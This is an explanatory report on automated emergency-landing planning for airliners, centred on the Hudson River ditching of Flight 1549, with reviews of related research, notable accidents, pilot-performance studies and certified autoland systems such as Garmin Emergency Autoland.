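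The low speed Atkins used, 160 knots, probably explains much of this. At the A320's best glide speed of about 223 knots, a 35° bank gives a turn radius of 1.03 nautical miles, almost twice the radius she used. An airliner flying at 160 knots would normally have its flaps partly out, which shortens the glide, so Atkins combined the tight turns of a slow aircraft with the long glide of a faster one. However, she left out the roughly 380 feet the aircraft could have gained by slowing from 185 knots to 160, and any thrust from the damaged engines.

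Atkins's scoring is also open to question. At *t*+8, the planner had enough spare height to give runway 13 a straight final approach of one nautical mile. That runway was almost certainly within reach four seconds earlier too, yet the planner chose runway 31 for its headwind, despite its short final approach. A designer might reasonably give more weight to spare height, because a gliding aircraft gets only one attempt at landing, although a headwind does matter on a 7,000-foot runway when the engines cannot provide reverse thrust. Atkins left the final weights to expert judgement.

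### Would a computer have made the runway?

Atkins concludes that her planner "could have enabled a safe return to a LaGuardia runway". Paul and colleagues write that the crew could have avoided a water landing with this information. Both conclusions depend on a computer detecting the emergency at once, an accurate estimate of how well the aircraft glides, and a pilot or autopilot following the route precisely.

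A computer would have difficulty recognizing the engine failure because the engines had not stopped completely. Atkins proposes that it compare the throttle setting with the thrust produced, which seems workable for a failure this severe. But a false alarm could send an aircraft into an unnecessary glide, so a designer would want some confirmation, and each second spent confirming the failure would reduce the distance the aircraft could glide. The pilots would also need time to accept the plan, since Atkins intended the computer to recommend a route and the crew to approve it, perhaps with the line on the display turning from red to green.

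The glide ratio is a bigger problem. In Paul and colleagues' results, raising it from 17.25 to 19 adds about eight seconds to the deadline. They propose measuring it in flight by dividing the distance covered by the height lost, and updating the plan as the measurements change. But their method requires ten seconds of steady descent, and Flight 1549 did not begin to descend until at least 16 seconds after the strike. The first measurement would have been available no earlier than about 26 seconds after the strike, when the last runway was already going out of reach on the lower estimate. For most of the time that a runway was reachable, the computer would have had to use a ratio chosen beforehand.

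The simulator trials in Toulouse show that reaching a runway also depends on how the aircraft is flown. Both calculations put LaGuardia within reach for an aircraft that turned back at once, but the NTSB's pilots failed in nearly half their attempts. The one attempt with a delayed turn, at 35 seconds, also failed, which fits Atkins's deadline but doesn't show which glide ratio was right. An autopilot might follow a planned route more accurately than those pilots did. Paul and colleagues flew some of their routes in a simulator and compared the planned and flown tracks, but reported no success rate.

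The late routes are also difficult to fly. At a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, every route from 20 seconds onward required a 45° bank, while the real crew banked 30° to 35° in their main turn. At 45° the wings must produce 1.41 times their normal lift, and the stalling speed rises by about 19%. Neither program checked its routes for hills or buildings. Pitt (2010) reported Airbus's warning that a failed return could have ended in the crowded neighbourhoods around LaGuardia.

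This kind of software can also miss routes that exist. Paul and colleagues' program found no route to Teterboro, though the researchers had landed there in their simulator.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that LaGuardia was probably within gliding distance for about half a minute. But the choice between a runway and the river depended on the probability of landing safely, which neither program calculated. Paul and colleagues list that calculation as future work, including the effects of wind, pilot error and leftover thrust. Atkins suggests telling the pilot how much spare height the aircraft would have at the runway, which is simpler and would at least show when a plan was marginal.

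A planner could have helped the crew even if it found no reachable runway. Both studies found that all of LaGuardia's runways were already out of reach when the controller first proposed one, about 54 seconds after the strike. If the crew had known by 35 seconds after the strike that they could reach no runway, they would have had nearly three minutes to prepare for the ditching instead of 75 seconds. But Atkins's planner did not model the river, so it produced no further plans once every runway was out of reach.

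### Wind, hills and other aircraft

Later researchers have worked on many of these gaps, mostly with light aircraft and drones. Wind is a basic problem for Dubins paths because an aircraft flying a circle through moving air does not trace a circle over the ground. In the 13.4-knot wind that Atkins used, an A320 making a half-turn at 160 knots would drift about 0.14 nautical miles. *Extensions to the Dubins Airplane Method* (Schopferer, 2026) replaces the circular arcs with the stretched curves that wind produces. It also gives equations that relate each turn or climb to the aircraft's limits of lift, structural load and thrust, so that a planner can reject a path the aircraft couldn't fly. The method assumes that the wind is constant and the same everywhere.

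Segal, Bar-Gill and Shimkin (2023), in *Altitude-Loss Optimal Glides in Engine Failure Emergencies*, added terrain. In a steady wind with no obstacles, the glide that loses the least height is a straight line at constant speed. If a hill blocks that line, they prove that the planner needs to consider only two points, one on each side of the hill. This keeps the calculation under three seconds. The planner repeats it after every 300 feet of descent, in case the wind has changed. In one of their examples, a 20° shift in a strong wind determines whether the pilot can reach a paved runway or has to land in a barren field. Their analysis also helps explain the steep banks in the Hudson study. For a given change of heading, a turn at 45° of bank loses the least height, provided the pilot flies it at the edge of a stall.

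Segal and colleagues also tested their planner in flight. On 30 July 2019, a crew simulated an engine failure in a Cessna 172 at 2,200 feet near Mount Tabor in Israel. The computer chose between two imaginary landing strips beyond the mountain and displayed a route round its northern side, which a test pilot followed. A second pilot kept the aircraft at its best glide speed with the engine running above idle. The flight shows that the software can run on board and that a pilot can follow its directions. However, it was a single flight by a professional test crew, and it did not include an unpowered glide or a landing.

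Researchers have also worked on Sullenberger's worst difficulty, holding enough speed. *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026) describes a way to calculate, for each turn and wind, a descent angle that keeps a gliding aircraft's speed within safe limits. The planner then builds its route only from manoeuvres flown at those angles. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) used the same approach in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*. They simulated a Cessna 182 flying 200 of their planned glides in steady winds of 7 and 15 knots, and its airspeed always stayed between 81 and 100 knots, within the limits they had set.

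Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2022), in *Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather*, tested an automatic system that planned and flew the approach in the commercial simulator X-Plane. Their simulated Cessna 172 reached the landing site from five starting positions in clear weather and under five settings of wind, gusts and turbulence. However, the winds were no stronger than 14 knots before gusts, and the system did not avoid obstacles. The clear-weather runs also began between 2,000 and 5,000 metres up. A typical glide lasted about ten minutes, so the roughly three seconds needed to plan each route hardly mattered.

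Tekaslan and Atkins simulated 1,000 engine failures over Washington, D.C., with a planner that searches for routes avoiding busy flight paths, no-fly zones and, in a second set of runs, densely populated areas. It took an average of 2.9 seconds to plan a route to the best landing site when it considered only air traffic, and 9 seconds when it also considered people on the ground. On Flight 1549, a nine-second delay would have shortened the distance the aircraft could glide by about a nautical mile. When the search takes too long, the planner uses a Dubins path instead, which takes well under a second to compute.

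The planner used the fallback mostly when the aircraft could barely reach a landing site. Those cases are the most like Flight 1549, and in them the newer planner has little advantage over a method Atkins was already using in 2010. The researchers also ensured that every case had at least one reachable site and that the planner knew the wind. The results therefore show how well the planner chooses a route when a site is reachable, but not how well it recognises that no site can be reached.

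If an aircraft in an emergency has no room to avoid others, the other aircraft must move out of its way. This is a practical concern, since Flight 1549 passed close above a helicopter. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) describes software that sends instructions to nearby aircraft once the emergency route is fixed. In more than 900 simulated forced landings using recorded Washington traffic, it found a solution for all 575 conflicts. The slowest took 5.7 seconds, including the planning and a one-second allowance for radio messages. The software assumes that the other aircraft receive and follow its instructions.

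### Choosing a place that is not a runway

The decision to stop looking for a runway saved Flight 1549. Automating that decision requires a map of possible landing places and a way to compare a river or a field with an airport that may be just out of range.

A European project called SafeNcy, which ran from late 2019 to the end of 2022, worked on software to help airliner crews choose an emergency route and landing site. That choice was still entirely manual, according to *SafeNcy*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research database. FRACS, one of the project's partners, said in its announcement *Get ready for a safe emergency landing with SafeNcy!* (2021) that the software offers crews both airports and off-airport sites. In *An automated airborne support tool for aircraft emergencies*, Saez and colleagues (2025) tested it on scenarios they had designed with expert pilots, mainly failures of all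 engines. They expect it to become an extra function of the flight management computer.

*A fuzzy based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* applies fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with graded judgements such as "rather short" instead of yes-or-no limits, to the same emergency. The program estimates the risk of each site within gliding distance and of the route to it, then shows the crew a ranked list. Its rules imitate the reasoning of airline pilots, so a crew can easily understand the ranking, but it also repeats any mistakes pilots make in judging landings that almost none of them have made. There are too few documented ditchings to check a risk score for a river against experience.

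Some researchers want the aircraft to act on such a choice itself. Grainger College of Engineering's *Illinois Researchers Creating Advanced Autopilot to Mimic the "Sully Factor"* (2020) describes plans for an autopilot that would combine camera images with maps and, if necessary, land somewhere other than an airport. Naira Hovakimyan, one of the project's leaders, said that Sullenberger had needed 32 seconds to understand what had happened and decide to land on the river. In fact, he committed to the river more than two minutes after the strike. The announcement gives the project's aims but no test results.

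Maps do not show whether a field is full of people. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection* (2026) uses a language model that can interpret images to judge landing sites for drones. In one test question, the model receives satellite images of places such as a railway depot and farmland, along with the day, the time and the fact that a football match is taking place nearby. It must sort the sites into suitable and unsuitable. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) gives a similar task to a model that receives photographs from a quadcopter's camera.

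This kind of judgement would be useful to an airliner crew and is hard to write as fixed rules. But an A320 can't come straight down on a small patch of ground as a quadcopter can. It needs a long, smooth surface, which has to be chosen from miles away. The satellite-image system also runs its model on remote computers, and its developers list the delay in getting an answer as one of its main limitations.

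## Pilots and automation in the wider accident record

Flight 1549 lost its engines, but its flight controls and sensors kept working. Route-planning software needs accurate sensor readings and an aircraft that responds to the autopilot. In several other well-known accidents, the crew lost their control surfaces or the computers received false readings, and some of these would be harder for a machine to handle than the Hudson ditching.

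### Failures outside the procedures

On 19 July 1989 a fan disk burst in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 cruising over Iowa. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move any control surface. They had no procedure for this, because the manufacturer had considered losing all three systems practically impossible. The autopilot could not control the aircraft either, because it relied on the same hydraulics.

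The crew learned by trial and error to turn by giving one wing engine more power than the other, and to control the descent by changing the power of both. Dennis Fitch, a pilot travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. The aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City but hit the ground hard and broke up, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. Other pilots tried to repeat the landing in simulators and always failed, according to *Pilotless*, a column by Peter Garrison in FLYING Magazine. If no other pilots could repeat it, Flight 232 is weak evidence of what an ordinary crew would achieve. Engineers later wrote software that steers by engine power alone.

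On 4 November 2010 a turbine disc burst in one engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. The aircraft's warning system displayed more than 40 messages in the first minute, many with a procedure for the crew to follow. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because a check captain was assessing the captain and a second check captain was supervising the first. They spent about 50 minutes on the messages and chose not to follow some of them, including instructions to move fuel through parts of the wing that might be leaking. The landing software produced no result until they changed the inputs, then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed safely in Singapore.

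Most of the A380's automation kept working, but it dealt with each fault separately. The pilots had to use their knowledge of how the systems fitted together to decide which instructions no longer made sense. They also had nearly two hours in the air, compared with three and a half minutes on Flight 1549.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, examines both flights and 12 other accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. The researchers found that these crews knew when to depart from a checklist and could improvise solutions to new problems. They conclude that pilots will probably remain necessary even with advanced technology, because of hidden software and hardware faults, unforeseen failures and large numbers of simultaneous alarms. The cases are good evidence that pilots can do these things,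 but the researchers chose them because the pilots had succeeded, so the sample cannot show how often pilots fail. No machine attempted the same emergencies, so the study also cannot compare pilots with automation.

### Automation with false readings

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send false values, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers were programmed to ignore such spikes, but could fail to do so when they came a certain time apart. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and twice pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first without effect, and later flew by hand to a nearby airfield. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Australian investigators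 knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s, so engineers would probably not have found the fault by test flying.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, as designed, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode that does not prevent a stall. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The readings recovered within about a minute, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning probably made the stall harder to recognise, because it cut out when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

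A fixed rule might have saved Flight 447. The aircraft had been in steady flight, and holding roughly the same pitch and power until the readings returned would probably have been enough. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommends training pilots in the same technique for sensor failures.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also began with a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle became too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read far too high. MCAS, which the pilots' manuals had not mentioned, pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

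Boeing then reminded pilots of a procedure for cutting power to the trim motor that MCAS used. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement. It had not tested this with the stall warning and conflicting speed readings that a failed sensor also produces. A 1997 experiment by Beringer and Harris, described by Chandra and colleagues, had already given some reason to doubt the assumption. Beringer and Harris gave 25 general aviation pilots a runaway trim fault in a light-aircraft simulator. The only fix was to pull the circuit breaker. On average, the pilots took 10 seconds to react and 35 seconds to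 pull the breaker, though one needed 110 seconds.

On Flight 447 the automation detected that its readings disagreed and handed control to the crew. In the other three accidents it kept acting on a false value. An automated system flying without pilots would have nobody to hand control to, so it would have to detect a bad reading and keep flying without using it.

### Two emergencies in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure at about 15,000 feet, the cockpit door burst open, and the noise made it hard for the pilots to hear each other. They put on oxygen masks, descended and returned to Portland, and all 177 people on board survived. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. The crew acted quickly in frightening conditions, but the engines,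 controls and sensors still worked, so the accident is weaker evidence of what automation cannot do than Flight 232 or Flight 72.

A closer parallel to the Hudson landing came on 29 December 2024, when birds struck Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Muan in South Korea. The crew broke off the approach, turned back and landed with the landing gear up. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a concrete structure that held landing antennas, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. In their preliminary report in January 2025, investigators said they had found bird remains in both engines. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, so the most important evidence is missing.

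In July 2025 investigators told bereaved families that the crew had shut down the less damaged engine. Families and pilots objected that this blamed the crew too early, and the investigators cancelled the planned public release. If the finding is right, a better display of engine damage could have made a big difference. The Hudson crew had no such display either, although their engines were too damaged to recover.

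### Rescues that leave little trace

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 had the same fault on a flight the evening before. The crew of that earlier flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and continued safely to Jakarta. Their defect report mentioned neither the trim switches nor the stall warning, and the rescue became public only because the next flight crashed.

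Journalists write about a few spectacular rescues, but most are recorded only in a maintenance log. Holbrook and colleagues compared this gap to Wald's missing bombers and also found a cultural reason for it. The pilots and air traffic controllers they interviewed regarded adapting to everyday disturbances as part of the job and saw little reason to report it. In a talk on the same work, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) pointed out that the data people have shapes how they think about both problems and solutions.

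Some of the missing evidence comes from cockpit observers, whose records gave the 20% malfunction rate on normal flights. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also reviewed serious incidents that crews had resolved safely, and malfunctions posed a threat in more than half of them. Malfunctions were a factor in 15%, or about four, of the 26 accidents it reviewed. The higher share among the safely resolved incidents suggests that crews usually cope with malfunctions. However, the observers counted any malfunction that the crew had to deal with, while accident investigators named only those that had contributed to the accident, so the 20% and the 15% measure different things.

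The confidential reports that Chandra and colleagues reviewed include rescues too ordinary to make the news. In one, a Boeing 737 crew saw the guidance bars on the captain's display flicker after take-off. One engine's power then rose unexpectedly, and warnings appeared for low fuel pressure and a trim problem, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel and was flying normally. The crew could not get a solution from the handbook or the airline's maintenance staff. They were flying over mountains at night, at the end of a long working day. They returned to the departure airport and landed above the normal landing weight, because burning off the extra fuel would have taken two and a half hours.

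Some flights can be counted both as pilot errors and as rescues by pilots. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew had not recognised the leak and opened a valve that fed more fuel into the leaking side, and both engines stopped. The same pilots then glided the aircraft for about 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. Sarter and colleagues list this flight among their rescues, but it could just as fairly appear in a database of pilot errors.

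Garrison writes in FLYING Magazine that for every crew that saved a flight, "you can find several that doomed one". He cites Flight 447 and Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew puzzled over a landing gear problem. He may be right about famous accidents, but he gives no count, and his examples come from accident files, which leave out most of the flights that crews saved.

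### How surprised pilots perform

Simulator experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the emergencies and record every result. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) that all 18 responded correctly when an emergency appeared as it did in training, but that they often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways. Geven attributes this to predictable drills, which require pilots to respond to an emergency but never to recognise one.

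*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of surprise by putting 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once with a warning and once without. The researchers first refreshed the pilots' knowledge of stall recovery and had them practise. They caused the stall by creating a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and by secretly trimming the nose up. For the surprise version, they told the pilots that a new experiment on disorientation had begun, and asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots did the surprise version first, so that practice would not distort the comparison.

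| Result for 20 pilots | Stall expected | Stall a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust before other actions | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough to stop further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 | 3 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

Surprise cut the number of steps that pilots performed correctly by more than half, from 46 out of a possible 80 to 20. Yet every pilot recovered whether or not they were surprised, and none came close to a critical safety limit. Surprised pilots lost only about 12% more height, and looking away from the instruments probably explains some of their delay. Each pilot also flew alone, without a colleague who might have called out the stall. A machine that always performed the steps in the right order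 would do far better than these pilots on procedure but no better on survival, so any comparison has to state which of the two it measures.

Results depend heavily on the type of training. In a later experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it under the same conditions, while the other ten had no warning and met the failures in a changing order, with different winds. All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable-practice group lost control. The groups were small, and the test came straight after the practice, so the experiment could not show how long the benefit would last.

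These figures are conditional success rates for an unfamiliar emergency, and such rates are rare in this field. They range from 20% to 90% among qualified airline pilots whose groups each had about half an hour of different practice. "As good as a human pilot" is therefore not a fixed standard, and a machine could easily beat one group while losing to the other.

Experience also affects how quickly pilots react. Sixteen pilots took part in an A320 simulator study that included unreliable airspeed, the failure that began the Flight 447 accident. The airline pilots took an average of 43 seconds to react, and the test pilots took 23. A computer could compare the sensors many times a second and would react much faster if its rules or training covered the failure. Casner's result suggests testing this by presenting the failure to the machine in forms that its developers did not use, as he did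 with the 747 pilots.

### The argument over human error

Companies that automate flying often cite accident statistics to make their case. Matthew George, chief executive of Merlin Labs, which is developing an AI pilot, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents and that reducing it would be "a pretty useful way to spend our time". He wants to put AI alongside human pilots and does not expect uncrewed passenger flights soon. Uber went further when it planned a network of air taxis. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as soon as possible.

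The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found manual flying errors in more than 60% of the accidents it reviewed. Some pilots had let the speed drop, and others had failed to take over properly after the autopilot or automatic thrust disconnected. An automated system that maintained its speed and never needed to hand control to a pilot could prevent many such accidents.

But automation could prevent fewer accidents than the 80% figure suggests. That is an upper estimate for accidents in which human error played some part, even if it wasn't the cause. Removing pilots would also leave other human errors, because people design, maintain and direct aircraft. Boeing's engineers decided that MCAS would rely on one sensor, and factory workers left the bolts out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

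Automation can also change how well pilots handle the work left to them. Chandra and colleagues cite a study of 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000, in which crews responded inappropriately to failures in 25% of cases on older aircraft and 4% on the newest. Better design may explain much of that improvement. But a 1998 industry study of engine failures found that accidents in which the crew mishandled an engine malfunction had stayed as common per departure over 20 years, even though engines had become much more reliable. Crews were therefore mishandling a larger share of malfunctions. One possible reason is that fewer pilots had started out as flight engineers, who knew engines well.

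The pilots' unions reply that accident statistics leave out the accidents pilots prevent. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, Ambrosi (2024), president of the Air Line Pilots Association, makes this argument mainly against plans for airliners with one pilot. Besides Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, he cites a near-collision in Austin, Texas, in 2023. A controller had cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off in dense fog while a FedEx Boeing 767 was about to land on the same runway. The FedEx crew saw the danger and climbed away.

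The Austin incident is the stronger of Ambrosi's two examples. A standard automatic landing system follows the radio beams to the runway and does not check whether another aircraft is on it. Still, a runway sensor or a data link between the two aircraft might have detected the conflict sooner, and a person made the original mistake. Ambrosi writes that there have been hundreds of similar cases, but he doesn't show how many would have become accidents with better automation and fewer pilots. Merlin has a product to sell and the union has jobs to protect, so neither side's choice of examples should count for much.

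The union also uses an estimate from Holbrook's work at NASA that pilots deal with about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident to which human error contributed. As a rough calculation, suppose a machine prevented that one accident by making no errors in normal flying, but also had to handle the 157,000 malfunctions. If one in 1,000 of these would end in an accident without a pilot's judgement, the machine would face 157 serious cases and would have to handle 99.4% of them successfully, failing in only one, to leave passengers no worse off. If only one in 100,000 were that serious, the machine would face about 1.6 such cases on average and could fail in almost two-thirds of them and still break even.

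Nobody knows which of these fractions is closer to the truth, and much of the dispute depends on it. Airlines could narrow the range by having observers and flight-data analysts record whether each malfunction required the crew to follow a checklist, choose between checklists, or find a solution that no checklist contained. Holbrook and colleagues recommend collecting such data on successful flights. Waiting for the accident rate to change would take too long. They note that at one fatal accident per ten million flights, the effect of a single safety measure can take up to six years to appear, and by then thousands of other changes have affected the rate too.

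The other missing number is how well a machine and a crew would each handle the same emergency. Researchers could give both the same unannounced failures in a simulator, including failures that the machine's developers had never seen. Airlines could also run the software on ordinary flights without connecting it to the controls, then compare what it would have done with what the crew did when something broke. This would test the software on thousands of real malfunctions and show how often it raised false alarms, but the flights would rarely include an emergency like Flight 232 or Flight 72.

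## Certified automatic landing systems in service

Regulators have approved two kinds of system that can land an aircraft without a pilot touching the controls. Airliners have landed automatically in fog since the late 1960s, and since 2020 some small aircraft have carried an emergency autoland system that needs no pilot. Both follow fixed rules. Unlike Atkins's route planner, they have a record in everyday service, and their design rules show which failures the engineers planned for.

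### How an airliner lands itself

Two radio beams from the runway guide the aircraft. The localiser marks the centreline, and the glide path marks a descent slope, usually about 3°. Receivers measure how far the aircraft is from each beam, and the autopilot corrects the error while the autothrottle holds the speed. Near the ground, the system uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the surface. At a set height, the autopilot raises the nose for the flare and the autothrottle reduces power. After touchdown, the autopilot uses the localiser again to keep the aircraft on the centreline during the rollout.

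Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001) dates the first automatic landing without visibility to March 1963, at Toulouse. In January 1969, an Air Inter Caravelle flying from Lyon to Paris made the first commercial landing in weather that required the system. The French regulator had approved it two months earlier, so certification began somewhat before the early 1970s date that Kelvey gives. In weather that requires automatic landing, pilots see the runway lights only about five seconds before touchdown. Airbus slides for a workshop of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, give the lowest runway visibility for the best-equipped aircraft as 75 metres, a distance an airliner covers in about one second at 140 knots.

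A pilot who can see so little could not reliably take over, so the equipment has to handle a failure by itself. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), a rule from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines two levels of protection. If a fail-passive system breaks down, it leaves the aircraft steady and on course, and the pilot takes over. A fail-operational system can complete the landing with its remaining parts. It typically has either two self-monitoring autopilots or three whose outputs the system compares, so that two can outvote a faulty one.

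Each fail-operational aircraft type has an alert height, which Airbus gives as 100 feet for the A320 and 200 feet for the A330. If part of the duplicated equipment fails above that height, the crew break off the approach and climb away (a go-around). Below that height, they ignore the failure and let the system land.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a fail-passive system to lose the ability to land automatically no more than once in 1,000 approaches, counting only failures in the last part of the descent. It requires total loss of a fail-operational system below the alert height to be "extremely remote". Airbus wrote in 2001 that nearly 100% of these approaches in airline service succeeded. The manufacturer gave no count, but airlines have used the system for decades in conditions where a serious weakness would have caused accidents.

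### Failures that take automatic landing away

An automatic landing needs a runway whose radio beams are accurate enough for landing and protected from interference. On the aircraft, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.113 Installed equipment* (2022) normally requires two beam receivers, a radio altimeter and, unless the aircraft can land safely without it, an anti-skid braking system. Landings in the lowest permitted visibility also require automatic speed control. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* includes models of headwinds, crosswinds and turbulence for simulated landings. The flight manual sets wind limits for each aircraft type, and the A320's crosswind limit for automatic landing is 20 knots.

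EASA defines an automatic landing system as including all the sensors, computers, actuators and power supplies it needs to reach touchdown, so it depends on much more than the autopilot. The table combines the European rules with what happened in two of the accidents described earlier.

| Failure | Effect on automatic landing |
|---|---|
| One duplicated autopilot, above the alert height | The crew normally go around |
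| One duplicated autopilot, below the alert height | The remaining equipment completes the landing |
| The runway's radio beams | The aircraft loses guidance to the runway but must still be able to go around automatically |
| Any single engine | A system that controls the rudder must still be able to land or go around without the pilot |
| Airspeed readings that disagree | The autopilot may disconnect, as on Air France Flight 447 |
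| All hydraulic systems | The autopilot cannot move the control surfaces, as on United Flight 232 |
| All engines | The single-engine rule does not apply, and the aircraft cannot normally follow the beam |

Losing even one engine can restrict an airline's use of an automatic landing system. The FAA (2012) made low-visibility landing with an engine out a separate, optional authorization.

The European single-engine rule does not cover the loss of every engine. An ordinary automatic landing would not work in that case, because without thrust the aircraft would descend too steeply to stay on the 3° approach slope. That slope takes an aircraft 19.1 feet forward (1 / tan 3°) for every foot of height it loses. In the Hudson studies, the A320's glide ratio without thrust was between 15.2 and 19 to 1 with the landing gear up. Lowering the gear and extending the flaps for landing makes the glide steeper.

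An aircraft joining the beam 2,000 feet above the runway would be 6.3 nautical miles from touchdown. At Atkins's glide ratio of 15.2 to 1, it could glide only 5.0 nautical miles in still air. To stay on the beam, an autopilot would have to keep raising the nose, slowing the aircraft towards a stall. Landing a gliding airliner requires different software, which has to fly a steeper approach than the beam and continuously assess the remaining height.

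Automatic landing also relies on being able to try again. The European rules allow the system's performance or faults to cause a go-around below 500 feet on up to 5% of approaches. A go-around delays an airliner with working engines by a few minutes. An aircraft without thrust cannot climb away, so the same fault could cause a crash.

### An autoland for an absent pilot

With an airliner's automatic landing system, the crew still chooses the airport, sets up the approach and deals with anything unusual. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, developed Emergency Autoland for flights where nobody can do these things. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the direct inspiration was the 1999 crash of a Learjet that lost cabin pressure over the United States. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before the crash, which killed all six people on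 board.

Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. Phil Straub, who heads the company's aviation division, told The Air Current that crosswinds were particularly challenging because pilots correct for them by feel, and engineers found those corrections hard to program. The FAA first certified the system in 2020.

Anyone on board can start the system by pressing a marked button. The British Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three situations in which it can also start by itself: a long period without pilot input, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level for some time, and a loss of cabin pressure. After a pressure loss, the autopilot first makes an emergency descent, by default turning the aircraft 90° to the left and descending to 15,000 feet, where people can breathe more easily. The FAA's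 *Emergency Autoland Overview* says the system then checks whether the pilot responds, and takes over if not. Pilots have about two minutes to cancel an automatic start and at most ten seconds to cancel after somebody presses the button. They can also disconnect the system at any time later.

Once active, the system sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last radio frequency. It normally holds the aircraft straight and level for 25 seconds before turning towards an airport. It searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter. Like Atkins's planner, it ranks them by factors including runway size, distance, terrain and weather. The airport must also have a published approach that uses satellite navigation, according to *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA (Franklin, 2021). The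 system can therefore use many small airports that lack the radio beams airliners need. It is unlikely to choose a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

A second radio message gives the reason for the emergency ("pilot incapacitation"), the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the expected time to landing. If the aircraft is too close to the start of the final approach, it circles to lose height. The autopilot then flies down to the runway using satellite positioning, and the radio altimeter helps it time the flare. On the ground, it steers along the centreline and brakes to a stop. On most aircraft types it then shuts down the engines, and a final message warns other pilots that the aircraft is blocking the runway.

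The system relies on other people to keep its path clear because it cannot detect other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or respond to collision warnings. It will not go around if something is on the runway, and some older software versions may choose a closed runway. These weaknesses might be acceptable when the alternative is an aircraft with no pilot, but they would be serious in routine use.

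### A working aircraft and no working pilot

Franklin warns that emergency autoland may not work if the aircraft has mechanical trouble, runs out of fuel or has flight controls that cannot move freely. Garmin's avionics and autopilot must also be working. The avionics run a self-test before each flight. Twin & Turbine (2019) reports that Garmin isolated some components, so a failed brake motor, for example, does not disable the whole system.

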